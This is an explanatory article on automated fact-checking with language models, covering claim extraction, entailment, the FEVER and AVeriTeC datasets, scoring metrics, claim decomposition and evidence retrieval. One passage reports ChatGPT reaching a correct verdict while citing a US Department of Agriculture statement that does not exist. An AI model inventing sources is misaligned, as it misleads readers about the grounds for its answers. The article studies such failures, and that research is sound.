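# Fact-checking claims with AI agents: finding evidence and judging whether it supports or refutes a claim

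## What it means to check a claim against evidence

Fact-checking means comparing a statement with evidence to find out whether it is true. Journalists have long checked their own articles, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check public claims by politicians and others. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) reports that checking a single claim takes several hours or even days. Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of this work. Most current systems use a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. In some of these systems, the model acts as an agent, which means that it chooses an action, such as a web search, and uses the result to choose the next one.

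The claims may come from people (a minister's speech, a social media post), web pages, or other language models. Models now write long reports full of citations, and a careful reader has many sentences to check.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Evidence is whatever passages, tables or records the checker holds the claim against, and the verdict is the label that comes out. Four verdicts are in common use. Take an invented town and the claim "Port Ellery used less water in 2024 than in 2023":

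| Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "The utility delivered 4.6 million cubic metres of water to Port Ellery in 2023 and 4.1 million in 2024." | supported |
| "Water use in Port Ellery rose by 6% in 2024, its third yearly rise in a row." | refuted |
| "In 2024 the council of Port Ellery voted to replace every water meter in the town." | not enough information |
| "The utility reports a fall of 5% for 2024. The regional regulator, which also counts private wells, reports a rise of 3%." | conflicting evidence |

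The claim is the same in every row. Only the evidence changes, and the verdict changes with it.

*Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014), which first defined the task, used a five-point scale from true to false instead of these labels. Vlachos and Riedel adapted the scale from the ratings of PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4. Of 221 statements that journalists there had checked, they judged only 106 suitable. They excluded statements about the future, about causes (such as whether a law changed a statistic) and about matters other than facts, as well as any whose verdict relied on data not available online.

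One of their examples shows the trouble with grades. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, had said that real household disposable income was rising. It had risen in the latest quarter, and it was higher in 2012 than in 2011. But it had fallen by 0.1% over the latest two quarters, and the total for the latest four quarters was below that for the previous four. Channel 4 rated the statement half true. The answer depended on which period "is rising" refers to, not on any problem with the figures.

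Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, replaced the grade with the narrower question of whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or replacing one name with another, producing 185,445 claims in all. Separately, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from labelled it supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

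The FEVER guidelines told annotators to be cautious about deciding that a sentence refutes a claim. For example, the right label for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" is not enough information when the evidence is "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer". Most people would say this sentence refutes the claim, but a person can hold two citizenships, and the sentence doesn't rule that out.

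FEVER's claims are artificial, though, and Wikipedia is an unusually tidy source. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators searched the open web for evidence, as far as possible on pages older than the claim, and recorded it as questions and answers. Someone who saw only those questions and answers then judged the claim, and the team discarded it if the verdicts still differed after a second round. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the set to 5,783 claims.

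AVeriTeC added a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", which covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. One claim in the dataset is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. No source contradicts another, so a program that only looks for disagreement between sources could miss that the claim is misleading.

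### When a passage supports a claim

A verdict of "supported" means that the evidence entails the claim. The term "textual entailment" comes from a series of contests, the first held in 2005, in which programs read pairs of short texts and decided whether one followed from the other. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H when people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". In fact-checking, T is the evidence and H is the claim. T can entail H without H entailing T. For example, "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

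Textual entailment is looser than the strict implication logicians use, where a text implies a claim only if there is no possible circumstance in which the text is true and the claim false. One text in the contest is about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as entailed because that is how people read the text, although in theory he could have been badly wounded that day and died in 1994. Ordinary background knowledge may also fill a gap. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives the example that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", even though Paris could conceivably have ended up in another country.

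In other cases, strict implication is far too loose a test of evidence. A text that contradicts itself can never be true, so it strictly implies every claim. Mathematical axioms strictly imply every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet, but no reader would accept a list of axioms as evidence for an unproved theorem.

Korman and colleagues also object to the 2006 wording. The text "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" clearly supports the conclusion that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing, but readers do not typically infer this because it never occurs to them. Conversely, a reader who knows only that John entered a raffle with a million tickets will infer that he most likely lost, even though the text leaves the result open. Korman and colleagues therefore propose that T entails H when a typical reader would be justified in inferring H from T, and they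 drop the word "likely".

The raffle has a close parallel in fact-checking. Journalists mostly pick claims that look false, so someone who guesses "false" before reading any evidence will probably be right, but that guess doesn't refute the claim.

Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues limit the use of background knowledge in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. The text and the reader's knowledge may entail the claim together, but the knowledge may not entail it alone. This rule is hard for a language model to follow because the model has learned so much in training. If a judge (the model that reads a claim with its evidence and returns a verdict) is given the passage about the water meters and answers "supported" because it learned in training that water use fell, its verdict is wrong even if water use did fall.

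The definition also relies on the judgment of a "typical" reader, but readers sometimes disagree. In the first contest, two annotators gave the same answer for roughly 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest.

### Why a supported claim may still be false

Entailment is a relation between texts. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", and Korman and colleagues point out that anyone can draw this inference without believing either sentence. Evidence from a respectable source can also entail a false claim. The utility in Port Ellery may have misread its meters, corrected its figures a month after the passage was written, or published figures for households and left out factories. "Supported" is then the right verdict on the passage even though the claim is false.

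A reported claim is easy to mistake for a fact. In one pair from the 2005 contest, the government claims in the text that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis is that two out of three Americans are fat. The annotators marked the hypothesis as entailed, but a fact-checker would want to distinguish what the government claims from what is true.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues write that their labels "relate only to the evidence recovered by annotators", and they warn against using the dataset for "truth-telling", for example in automatic content moderation. Their annotators could cite sites from a list of known sources of misinformation, and 85 answers in the dataset rely on such sites. This can be reasonable, because tracing a claim to an untrustworthy site is one way to argue against it. Software that only compares a claim with the information it finds cannot make that argument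 because, as Quelle and Bovet note, it assumes that information is trustworthy.

A system can also reach the right verdict without real evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave ChatGPT the claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly answered "supported", but cited a statement from the US Department of Agriculture that does not exist. To guard against this problem, both FEVER and AVeriTeC have scores that give credit for a verdict only if the system has also found adequate evidence. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER chose the right label for 50.9% of the claims, but its score fell to 31.9% when they also required the right evidence.

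### One document or the whole web

Sometimes the evidence is already given, as when an editor checks whether a summary matches an article or whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The task is then only to judge entailment, and "not enough information" means that the document neither supports nor refutes the claim.

A system that checks claims against the web has to find the evidence first, which Thorne and colleagues name as the key difference between verifying a claim and recognising entailment. The claim's wording may be little help in the search. In their example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without mentioning Fiji. "Not enough information" also becomes a weaker verdict, because a better search might have found evidence.

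Searching the web also widens the gap between support and truth. Someone who supplies a document has usually already decided that it is worth checking against, but a system searching the web must choose among sources of every quality. Searching can also catch mistakes that a single document would hide. If an article and its summary contain the same wrong figure, the error will only show up when the system checks another source.

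### From text to verdict

Vlachos and Riedel based their plan for software on how journalists work. The software would extract the statements to check, turn them into questions, get answers from suitable sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. Most later systems follow roughly this order. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design in its simplest form as two stages, retrieving evidence and predicting the verdict from it. Real text also requires work before and after those stages.

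Suppose a text says "Port Ellery, the largest town in the county, used less water in 2024 than in 2023". Extraction splits this into two sub-claims, one about size and one about water, because each needs its own evidence. The system searches for passages on each, and the judge reads each sub-claim with its passages and returns a verdict. If the evidence supports the sub-claim about water but refutes the one about size, entailment doesn't determine whether the whole sentence should be rated false or mostly right, so the designer has to pick a rule for combining the verdicts.

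In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order and number of steps in advance, while an agent chooses them as it works. Quelle and Bovet gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to Google. The model wrote a query, received ten results, and then either gave its verdict or wrote another query, for at most three rounds. Each new query could therefore depend on earlier results. For example, an agent that finds that the utility's figures exclude private wells can then search for the regulator's figures. This flexibility also means that an early misreading can send all the later searches in the wrong direction.

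### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

To measure any of these systems, researchers run it on claims for which annotators have already settled the verdicts. Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. Precision and recall look at one label at a time. Precision for "refuted" is the share of correct cases among the claims that the system called refuted. Recall for "refuted" is the share of the truly refuted claims that the system caught. A system that uses the label only for flagrant falsehoods will have high precision and low recall. The F1 score joins the two in one number, which stays close to the lower of them:

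F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all the labels, with a rare label counting as much as a common one.

The choice between accuracy and macro-F1 matters when some labels are more common than others. A judge that defaults to "refuted" might give that answer for 98 of 100 claims and correctly answer "supported" for the other two. The F1 score of any label it never uses counts as zero.

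| Label | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuted | 80 | 80/98 = 0.82 | 80/80 = 1.00 | 0.90 |
| supported | 10 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
| not enough information | 5 | none returned | 0/5 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
| conflicting evidence | 5 | none returned | 0/5 = 0.00 | 0.00 |

The judge gets 82 claims right, so its accuracy is 82%. Its macro-F1 is (0.90 + 0.33 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.31.

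Real test sets are similar. In the 500 AVeriTeC claims that researchers use for development, 61.0% are refuted, 24.4% supported, 7.6% conflicting and 7.0% without enough evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would be 61% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.19. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 53.2% on these claims without any evidence, while InFact, a system that uses the same model with evidence, scored 72.4%. Evidence and the machinery for using it therefore added 19 points. But GPT-4o alone did worse than always answering "refuted" would, and InFact did only 11 points better.

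With real models, the two measures are usually closer than in the invented example, though Usmanova and colleagues warn that they can differ by up to 20 points for the same model. The scores for individual labels explain the difference. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their 2023 model the annotated evidence, it reached an F1 of 0.74 for refuted claims and 0.15 for conflicting evidence. Its precision on conflicting evidence was 10%, meaning that it was wrong nine out of ten times when it returned that label. Macro-F1 makes such a weakness visible, but it is also unstable, because a quarter of the score on the development set depends on just 38 claims with conflicting evidence.

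## Turning a text into claims that can be checked

A speech or report mixes facts with advice and opinion, uses pronouns for people named a page earlier, and often puts several facts in one sentence. A system therefore has to take four steps before it can look for evidence. First, it selects the sentences that state something checkable. Second, it resolves any ambiguity in each sentence, or discards the sentence if it can't. Third, it decontextualises the remaining sentences, rewriting them so that a reader can understand each one without the surrounding text. Finally, it decomposes them into sub-claims.

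*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that does all this with a series of prompts to a language model. Claimify takes a question and a model's answer, and works through the answer one sentence at a time, with the five preceding sentences as context.

Suppose someone asks a model how Port Ellery is saving water, and the answer includes these sentences: "The Port Ellery water utility replaced its oldest pipes in 2023. The following year it cut leaks by a fifth and raised prices for the heaviest users, a reminder that patience pays." The second sentence changes like this:

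| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Select | The following year it cut leaks by a fifth and raised prices for the heaviest users. |
| Resolve ambiguity | In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility cut leaks by a fifth and raised prices for the heaviest users. |
| Decontextualise | In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility cut leaks [from its pipes] by a fifth [compared with the year before] and raised [water] prices for the heaviest users. |
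| Decompose | (a) In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility cut leaks [from its pipes] by a fifth [compared with the year before]. (b) In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility raised [water] prices for the heaviest users. |

Claimify uses brackets for information that the question or context implies but the sentence doesn't state. These additions are less reliable than the rest of the claim. Here, the utility may have compared 2024 with some earlier year. Claimify has no separate decontextualisation stage. It fills in names and pronouns while resolving ambiguity, and adds the bracketed information while decomposing the sentence into claims.

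### Selecting what can be checked

Claimify first prompts a model to decide whether a sentence contains a "specific and verifiable proposition". The proposition doesn't have to be true or relevant to the question at this point. Advice, opinion, speculation and sentences that only introduce a list don't count. If only part of a sentence is checkable, the model keeps that part, so "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of effective leadership" becomes "John is the CEO of Company X". The model answers three times, and the sentence goes to the next step if the model finds something to check at least twice.

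Many earlier systems looked for claims worth checking, such as those that the public cares about or that could do harm. Metropolitansky and Larson don't select claims this way because they consider it subjective. But people also disagree about what is checkable. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. In their first practice round, they scored only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their score reached 0.72 after they discussed their differences.

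They found something checkable in 63% of the sentences used for the comparison, and Claimify's judgments matched theirs on 91.8% of the sentences. SAFE, an earlier method with no instructions for sentences that contain no facts, matched on 65.0%, hardly better than always answering "yes". Another method, VeriScore, was too strict and missed about a third of the checkable sentences. The comparison may slightly overstate Claimify's accuracy because it leaves out sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous.

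A method can also select the right sentence but lose important details from it. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a poor method might extract the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes. To measure such losses, Metropolitansky and Larson broke each sentence into separate pieces of information. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the checkable pieces, so about one in eight was left out and could not be judged. DnD, a method by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, covered 92.2%, but it also turned four-fifths of the uncheckable pieces into claims.

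### Resolving ambiguity or giving up

Claimify checks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is when it's unclear what a word refers to, like "it" in the Port Ellery sentence. Structural ambiguity is when the parts of a sentence can fit together in more than one way. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify prompts a model to judge whether readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on the meaning. They would if the context said that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use. If it only called both companies "environmental pioneers", they wouldn't, and Claimify would drop the sentence.

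One of the sentences it dropped began "According to CNN", praised solar power, and added that solar could dominate the US grid in as little as ten years. The context didn't show which year to count from. It was also unclear whether the prediction was CNN's or the writer's, which affects what evidence to look for.

Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence entirely, even if parts of it are clear, and it can be too strict. It dropped a sentence crediting Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger and others with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory, because some of them might have worked on only one of the two. Most people would just check that sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how often Claimify is right about ambiguity, so nobody knows how many good claims it loses this way. The alternative is to make the model choose the most likely meaning from its memory, but then the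 system may check something the author never said.

### Testing whether a claim has enough context

It is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Suppose "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, and Smith opposes regulating AI. The claim looks complete, but a search might find his views on AI, which would refute it even though the original sentence was true. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure George W. Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but it has enough context because only one court fits.

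Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging context by its effect on the verdict. A model first writes the fullest version of the claim that the source allows. The system then searches separately for evidence on the original claim and on the full version, and a judge decides whether the evidence from each search supports the version it was for. If the original claim is supported, the judge also checks whether the same evidence supports the full version.

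With Google as the search engine, 16.3% of Claimify's claims needed no more context. For 11.5%, adding the missing context changed the verdict. Another 7.9% were supported with and without that context, but the evidence for the original claim didn't support the fuller one, so a system can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a search on "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a John Miller who designs buildings, when the source was about Stephen Miller, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

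However, adding context to a claim can evidently make a search miss supporting evidence. In 5.8% of cases, the search on the full version found no support, while the evidence for the original claim supported both versions.

Overall, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had no problem, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for the three other methods. With Bing, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was small enough to be due to chance. About a fifth of claims had a problem under all four methods, even though their prompts were quite different. Some of these problems may come from the search or the judge, since two searches for the same fact can return different pages.

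### Splitting into sub-claims

The last prompt tells the model to produce the "simplest possible discrete units of information" and to imagine a group of fact-checkers who will each see only one sub-claim, without the question, the context or the other sub-claims. The model must also keep track of who said what. If John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the sub-claim must state that John highlights it, because "transparent communication is important" is a different claim.

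A single sentence can yield many sub-claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One example in the prompt, a sentence about two people who discuss how mentorship and networking can lead to promotions and raises, becomes 12 sub-claims. In the tests, Claimify produced an average of 3.3 claims from each sentence that had any.

Some sub-claims add information that is not in the source. When OpenAI's GPT-4o did the splitting for both methods, the source entailed 99.0% of Claimify's claims but only 89.1% of DnD's. Splitting can also remove an error from the text. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) warns that a splitter can replace a wrong date of birth with the right one, which leads the judge to approve a false sentence.

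Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) checked by hand how Google's Gemini 3 Flash had split 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions into claims. They found faults in 11, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits, but no inventions or omissions. Correcting all the faults changed the passages' scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

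A harder problem is that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, one for each state, but it could be split further to include "California exists". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared several splitting methods on the same model-written biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of sub-claims supported by the original text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. Any score that counts sub-claims therefore depends partly on the splitting method, and trivial sub-claims can inflate it.

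### Why splitting and context pull against each other

Decomposition removes context that decontextualisation then restores. Very small sub-claims leave the judge with fragments that lack context, but restoring all of it makes every sub-claim repeat most of the original sentence, so there is little point in splitting it.

Relations between facts are the easiest thing to lose when a text is split into claims. One method in the Claimify tests split a sentence about gene therapy into claims that it aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected versions of faulty genes, and that it targets affected cells. Each claim follows from the sentence, but none includes its main point, that gene therapy treats disease by delivering those genes. A judge could approve all three without checking that point.

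Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how much accuracy is lost with an especially rigid way of splitting claims. Small open models filled in slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and looked for evidence on each slot separately. On claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia test set, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. This method can fail when each slot is supported by a different document and the documents describe different events.

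As a remedy, they had the model compare the extracted passages with the full claim again before settling the verdict. This brought Gemma back up to 78.7%. It recovered about half of the accuracy lost across the ten combinations of model and test set where splitting had done harm. *DnDScore*, by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, also argues for showing the judge the context, according to Dey and Collomosse.

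### What splitting does to the verdict

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether splitting a claim makes verdicts more accurate. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), Pan and colleagues reported better accuracy with *ProgramFC*, which splits a complex claim into questions and finds evidence for each. *MiniCheck* (2024), which tested claims against documents that were already given, found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller specialised judges. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, because a claim typically had two to four sub-claims.

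Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the judges. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang) that splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones. This makes sense, because a strong judge can consider several facts at once. Older results may therefore overstate how much splitting helps current models.

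Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that the evidence matters more. They used an OpenAI model to split 399 complex Twitter claims from five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

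Alibaba's Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. It received the claim with either all its evidence or its sub-claims. In the "repeated" set-up, all the claim's evidence appeared after every sub-claim. In the "matched" set-up, each sub-claim came with only the sentences the annotators marked for it.

| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.564 |
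| Sub-claims with correct labels, repeated evidence | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, repeated evidence | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's own labels, repeated evidence | 0.434 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's own labels, matched evidence | 0.596 |

When the judge was given the correct label of every sub-claim, matched evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.0625 over judging the whole claim at once. Repeated evidence raised it by 0.023, which could be due to chance. No working system would have these labels, and without them matched evidence did slightly worse than no splitting. So 0.0625 is what splitting can gain when someone has already chosen the right evidence and correctly labelled every sub-claim. Even then the judge's macro-F1 was only 0.627, so either it combined the labels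 badly or some claims' labels didn't follow from those of their sub-claims.

A real system has to predict the labels. When Qwen predicted them and had matched evidence, it scored 0.596, but its scores varied so much between runs that its lead over checking the whole claim may be due to chance. With repeated evidence, which is closest to what a simple automatic pipeline would do, its score fell to 0.434, much worse than checking the whole claim.

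Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence and unlabelled sub-claims on two other datasets. On 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources for each claim, macro-F1 fell by 0.067. On 163 claims about COVID-19 there was no clear difference.

They also found that wrongly labelling a sub-claim "unverified" does less harm than wrongly labelling it "true" or "false". They compared Qwen's labels with those of a small neural network trained for the task. The network was clearly worse at labelling sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 against Qwen's 0.57. But when the judge used the network's labels with matched evidence, the score for whole claims was 0.584, almost the same as with Qwen's. They explain this by the network's caution, as it labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified" and Qwen only 16%. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only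 two labellers, and the network's results varied widely between runs. The network's caution also meant that it caught just 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with Qwen's 31%.

### Training a model to split

The best size for a sub-claim may depend on the judge, so a system could learn it. Lu and colleagues found that a judge using Meta's Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence was most confident when each sub-claim held one fact, while another using Google's older T5-3B was most confident with four. They trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a sub-claim in two, and rewarded the network when the judge became more confident.

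For claims from the search engine Perplexity that held two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12. For claims from ChatGPT, the network also learned to raise the judge's confidence, but accuracy did not improve. On four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65 with the network and between 0.81 and 0.89 with fixed prompts.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, instead trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding it for leading the judge to correct verdicts and for writing good sub-claims. Their prompt resembles Claimify's, but also has the model list relations such as cause, comparison and attribution before it splits anything. Over six test settings, the trained model's macro-F1 averaged 0.718, compared with 0.692 for the same model without this training and 0.711 for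 a Llama model fifty times its size.

Their comparison also shows that splitting a text too much or too little hurts performance. A prompt from the scoring method FActScore produced 22.9 sub-claims per text on average and a macro-F1 of 0.655. The method of Lu and colleagues produced 1.7 and scored 0.659. Magomere and colleagues' own model produced 8.1. On long Copilot answers, it recognised 50% of the answers that the evidence didn't support, while Lu and colleagues' method recognised only 8%. Such answers usually contain many true statements too, and a search on the whole text is unlikely to find evidence against the false one.

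### When to split

A sentence with one fact should stay whole. A sentence with two or three facts usually should too, if the document to check it against is already at hand and the judge is a strong model. In that case splitting costs more, and each extra sub-claim is another chance to make a mistake.

Splitting a claim is worthwhile when its parts need different evidence and the system will search for each part separately. If the judge will see the same passages for every part, the results from Akhter and colleagues suggest keeping the claim whole. Long answers need at least some splitting, or their errors will go unnoticed.

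Splitting a claim can also improve the evidence cited for a verdict, which accuracy doesn't measure. On one of the test sets that Dey and Collomosse used, Llama 3.1 8B judged whole claims with 67.4% accuracy, but an automatic check found that the passage it cited entailed the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. When the claims were split into slots, accuracy fell to 51.4% and that share rose to 72.5%. Someone who wants to inspect the evidence, or to correct one wrong detail in a sentence, may accept some loss of accuracy, though 16 points is a lot.

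Even after splitting a sentence, the system should compare the evidence with the full sentence before giving a verdict. The Port Ellery sentence splits well because leaks and prices are in different records and neither explains the other. "The utility cut leaks by a fifth by replacing its oldest pipes" does not split well. The utility may have replaced the pipes and leaks may have fallen by a fifth, but the sentence is still wrong if leaks fell because the utility lowered the water pressure.

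## Finding the evidence

Once a system has a clear sub-claim, such as "In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility cut leaks by a fifth", it writes one or more search queries, runs them, opens the resulting pages, splits them into passages, ranks the passages and gives the best few to the judge. If any of these steps misses or discards the evidence, the judge can't recover it.

*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes several queries for each sub-claim, phrased as questions and varied with synonyms. Google returns ten results per query. The system drops sites with poor ratings for accuracy, opens the highest-ranked page that remains, and uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to pick out the relevant passages from the full text. Many earlier systems read only the snippets on the results page. A snippet might show that a utility has published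 its leak figures, while the figures are in a table further down the page.

A system that searches a fixed collection can split the pages into passages in advance. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) split 5.4 million Wikipedia pages into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each. A search returned at most 40 passages, and the judge was given at most eight.

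Short passages are easy to rank, but they can separate sentences that support a claim only when read together. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, looked for the sentences that support claims in Wikipedia biographies. When a claim in the body of an article needed more than one sentence from its source, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. Recall, the share of the evidence sentences that the search found, fell by more than ten points when a claim needed two sentences instead of one, and by as much again when it needed three. Longer passages would keep more of the evidence together, but make it harder to tell which sentence supports the claim.

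### Matching words and matching meanings

The older way to rank passages is to compare their words with those of the query. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a passage and the fewer passages contain it, so "Ellery" counts for much more than "water". BM25 refines this idea. Its score for a passage is a sum over the words of the query:

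score = sum of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

IDF measures how rare the word is, f is the number of times it occurs in the passage, and L is the length of the passage divided by the average length. With the standard settings, k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds its IDF to the score. Five occurrences add only 1.9 times as much, so a passage can't rank first just by repeating one word. A single occurrence in a passage twice the average length adds 0.7 times as much, because a long passage is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

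The newer method uses a trained neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the system that Pavlíček and colleagues built). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's.

Each method has its own blind spot. Here are three invented passages that a search on the Port Ellery sub-claim might turn up:

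| Passage | Word matching | Learned vectors | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Losses from the town's mains fell from 1 million cubic metres to 0.8 million last year." | low: no important word in common | high: same subject | supports the claim, if the page is about Port Ellery in 2024 |
| "The Port Ellery water utility will hold a meeting about leaks in 2024." | high: six words in common | middling | none |
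| "In 2024 the Port Emery water company reduced leakage by 20%." | middling: lacks "Ellery" | high: almost the same meaning | none: wrong town |

Many systems therefore combine the two. Pavlíček and colleagues scored each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appeared on, with the top passage at rank 0. A passage in third place on both lists scores 0.032, while one that tops one list but is missing from the other scores 0.017. A reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and a passage together, then puts the best candidates in order.

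On the full Wikipedia collection, 128 of the tested claims had annotated evidence. BM25 found all of the evidence for 86 of them, vector search for 111, and the two combined for 109. But vector search isn't always better. When Walden and colleagues searched the sources that Wikipedia cites, BM25 returned 68% of the evidence sentences in its first five results, while one vector model, ColBERTv2, returned 76% and another, Stella, only 61%. Reranking BM25's first ten results also raised its share to 76%, so a good reranker helped about as much here as switching to ColBERTv2.

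Neither method helps much when the evidence is a chain of passages. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, and a system has no reason to search for Alder until it has read the other two.

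A system can find evidence by following recorded relations between things instead of comparing texts for similarity. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Mira – founded – Acme", and searches the web only if the graph doesn't settle the claim. The system beat earlier ones by over five points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the labels), but it also differs from them in other ways, so the graph may not explain the whole gain.

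### Why searching for a claim finds the claim

Both methods look for text that resembles the query. If the query is the claim itself, the closest match is often another page that makes the same claim. A page with the correct facts may use different words, and its author may never have heard of the claim.

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined the Google results stored with 100 false or misleading claims. They chose claims for which an automatic filter had found no published fact-check among the results. For 40 claims, some results supported the claim, and in 35 of those cases the supporting page was itself misinformation. Only 15 claims had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check.

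People who search to check a story run into the same problem. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed Americans news articles within two days of publication and encouraged half of the participants to search online before judging them. Searching made them 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. In another experiment, participants judged an article before and after searching. Among those who had first correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when corrections had had time to appear.

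Aslett and colleagues attribute this partly to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Unreliable outlets copy one another's stories, so one false report can look like several. They also use distinctive phrases that lead searchers back to them. One article in the study warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* reports that only low-quality news sources use that term. Participants used an article's headline or web address in about one in ten searches, and more than half of those searches returned further misinformation.

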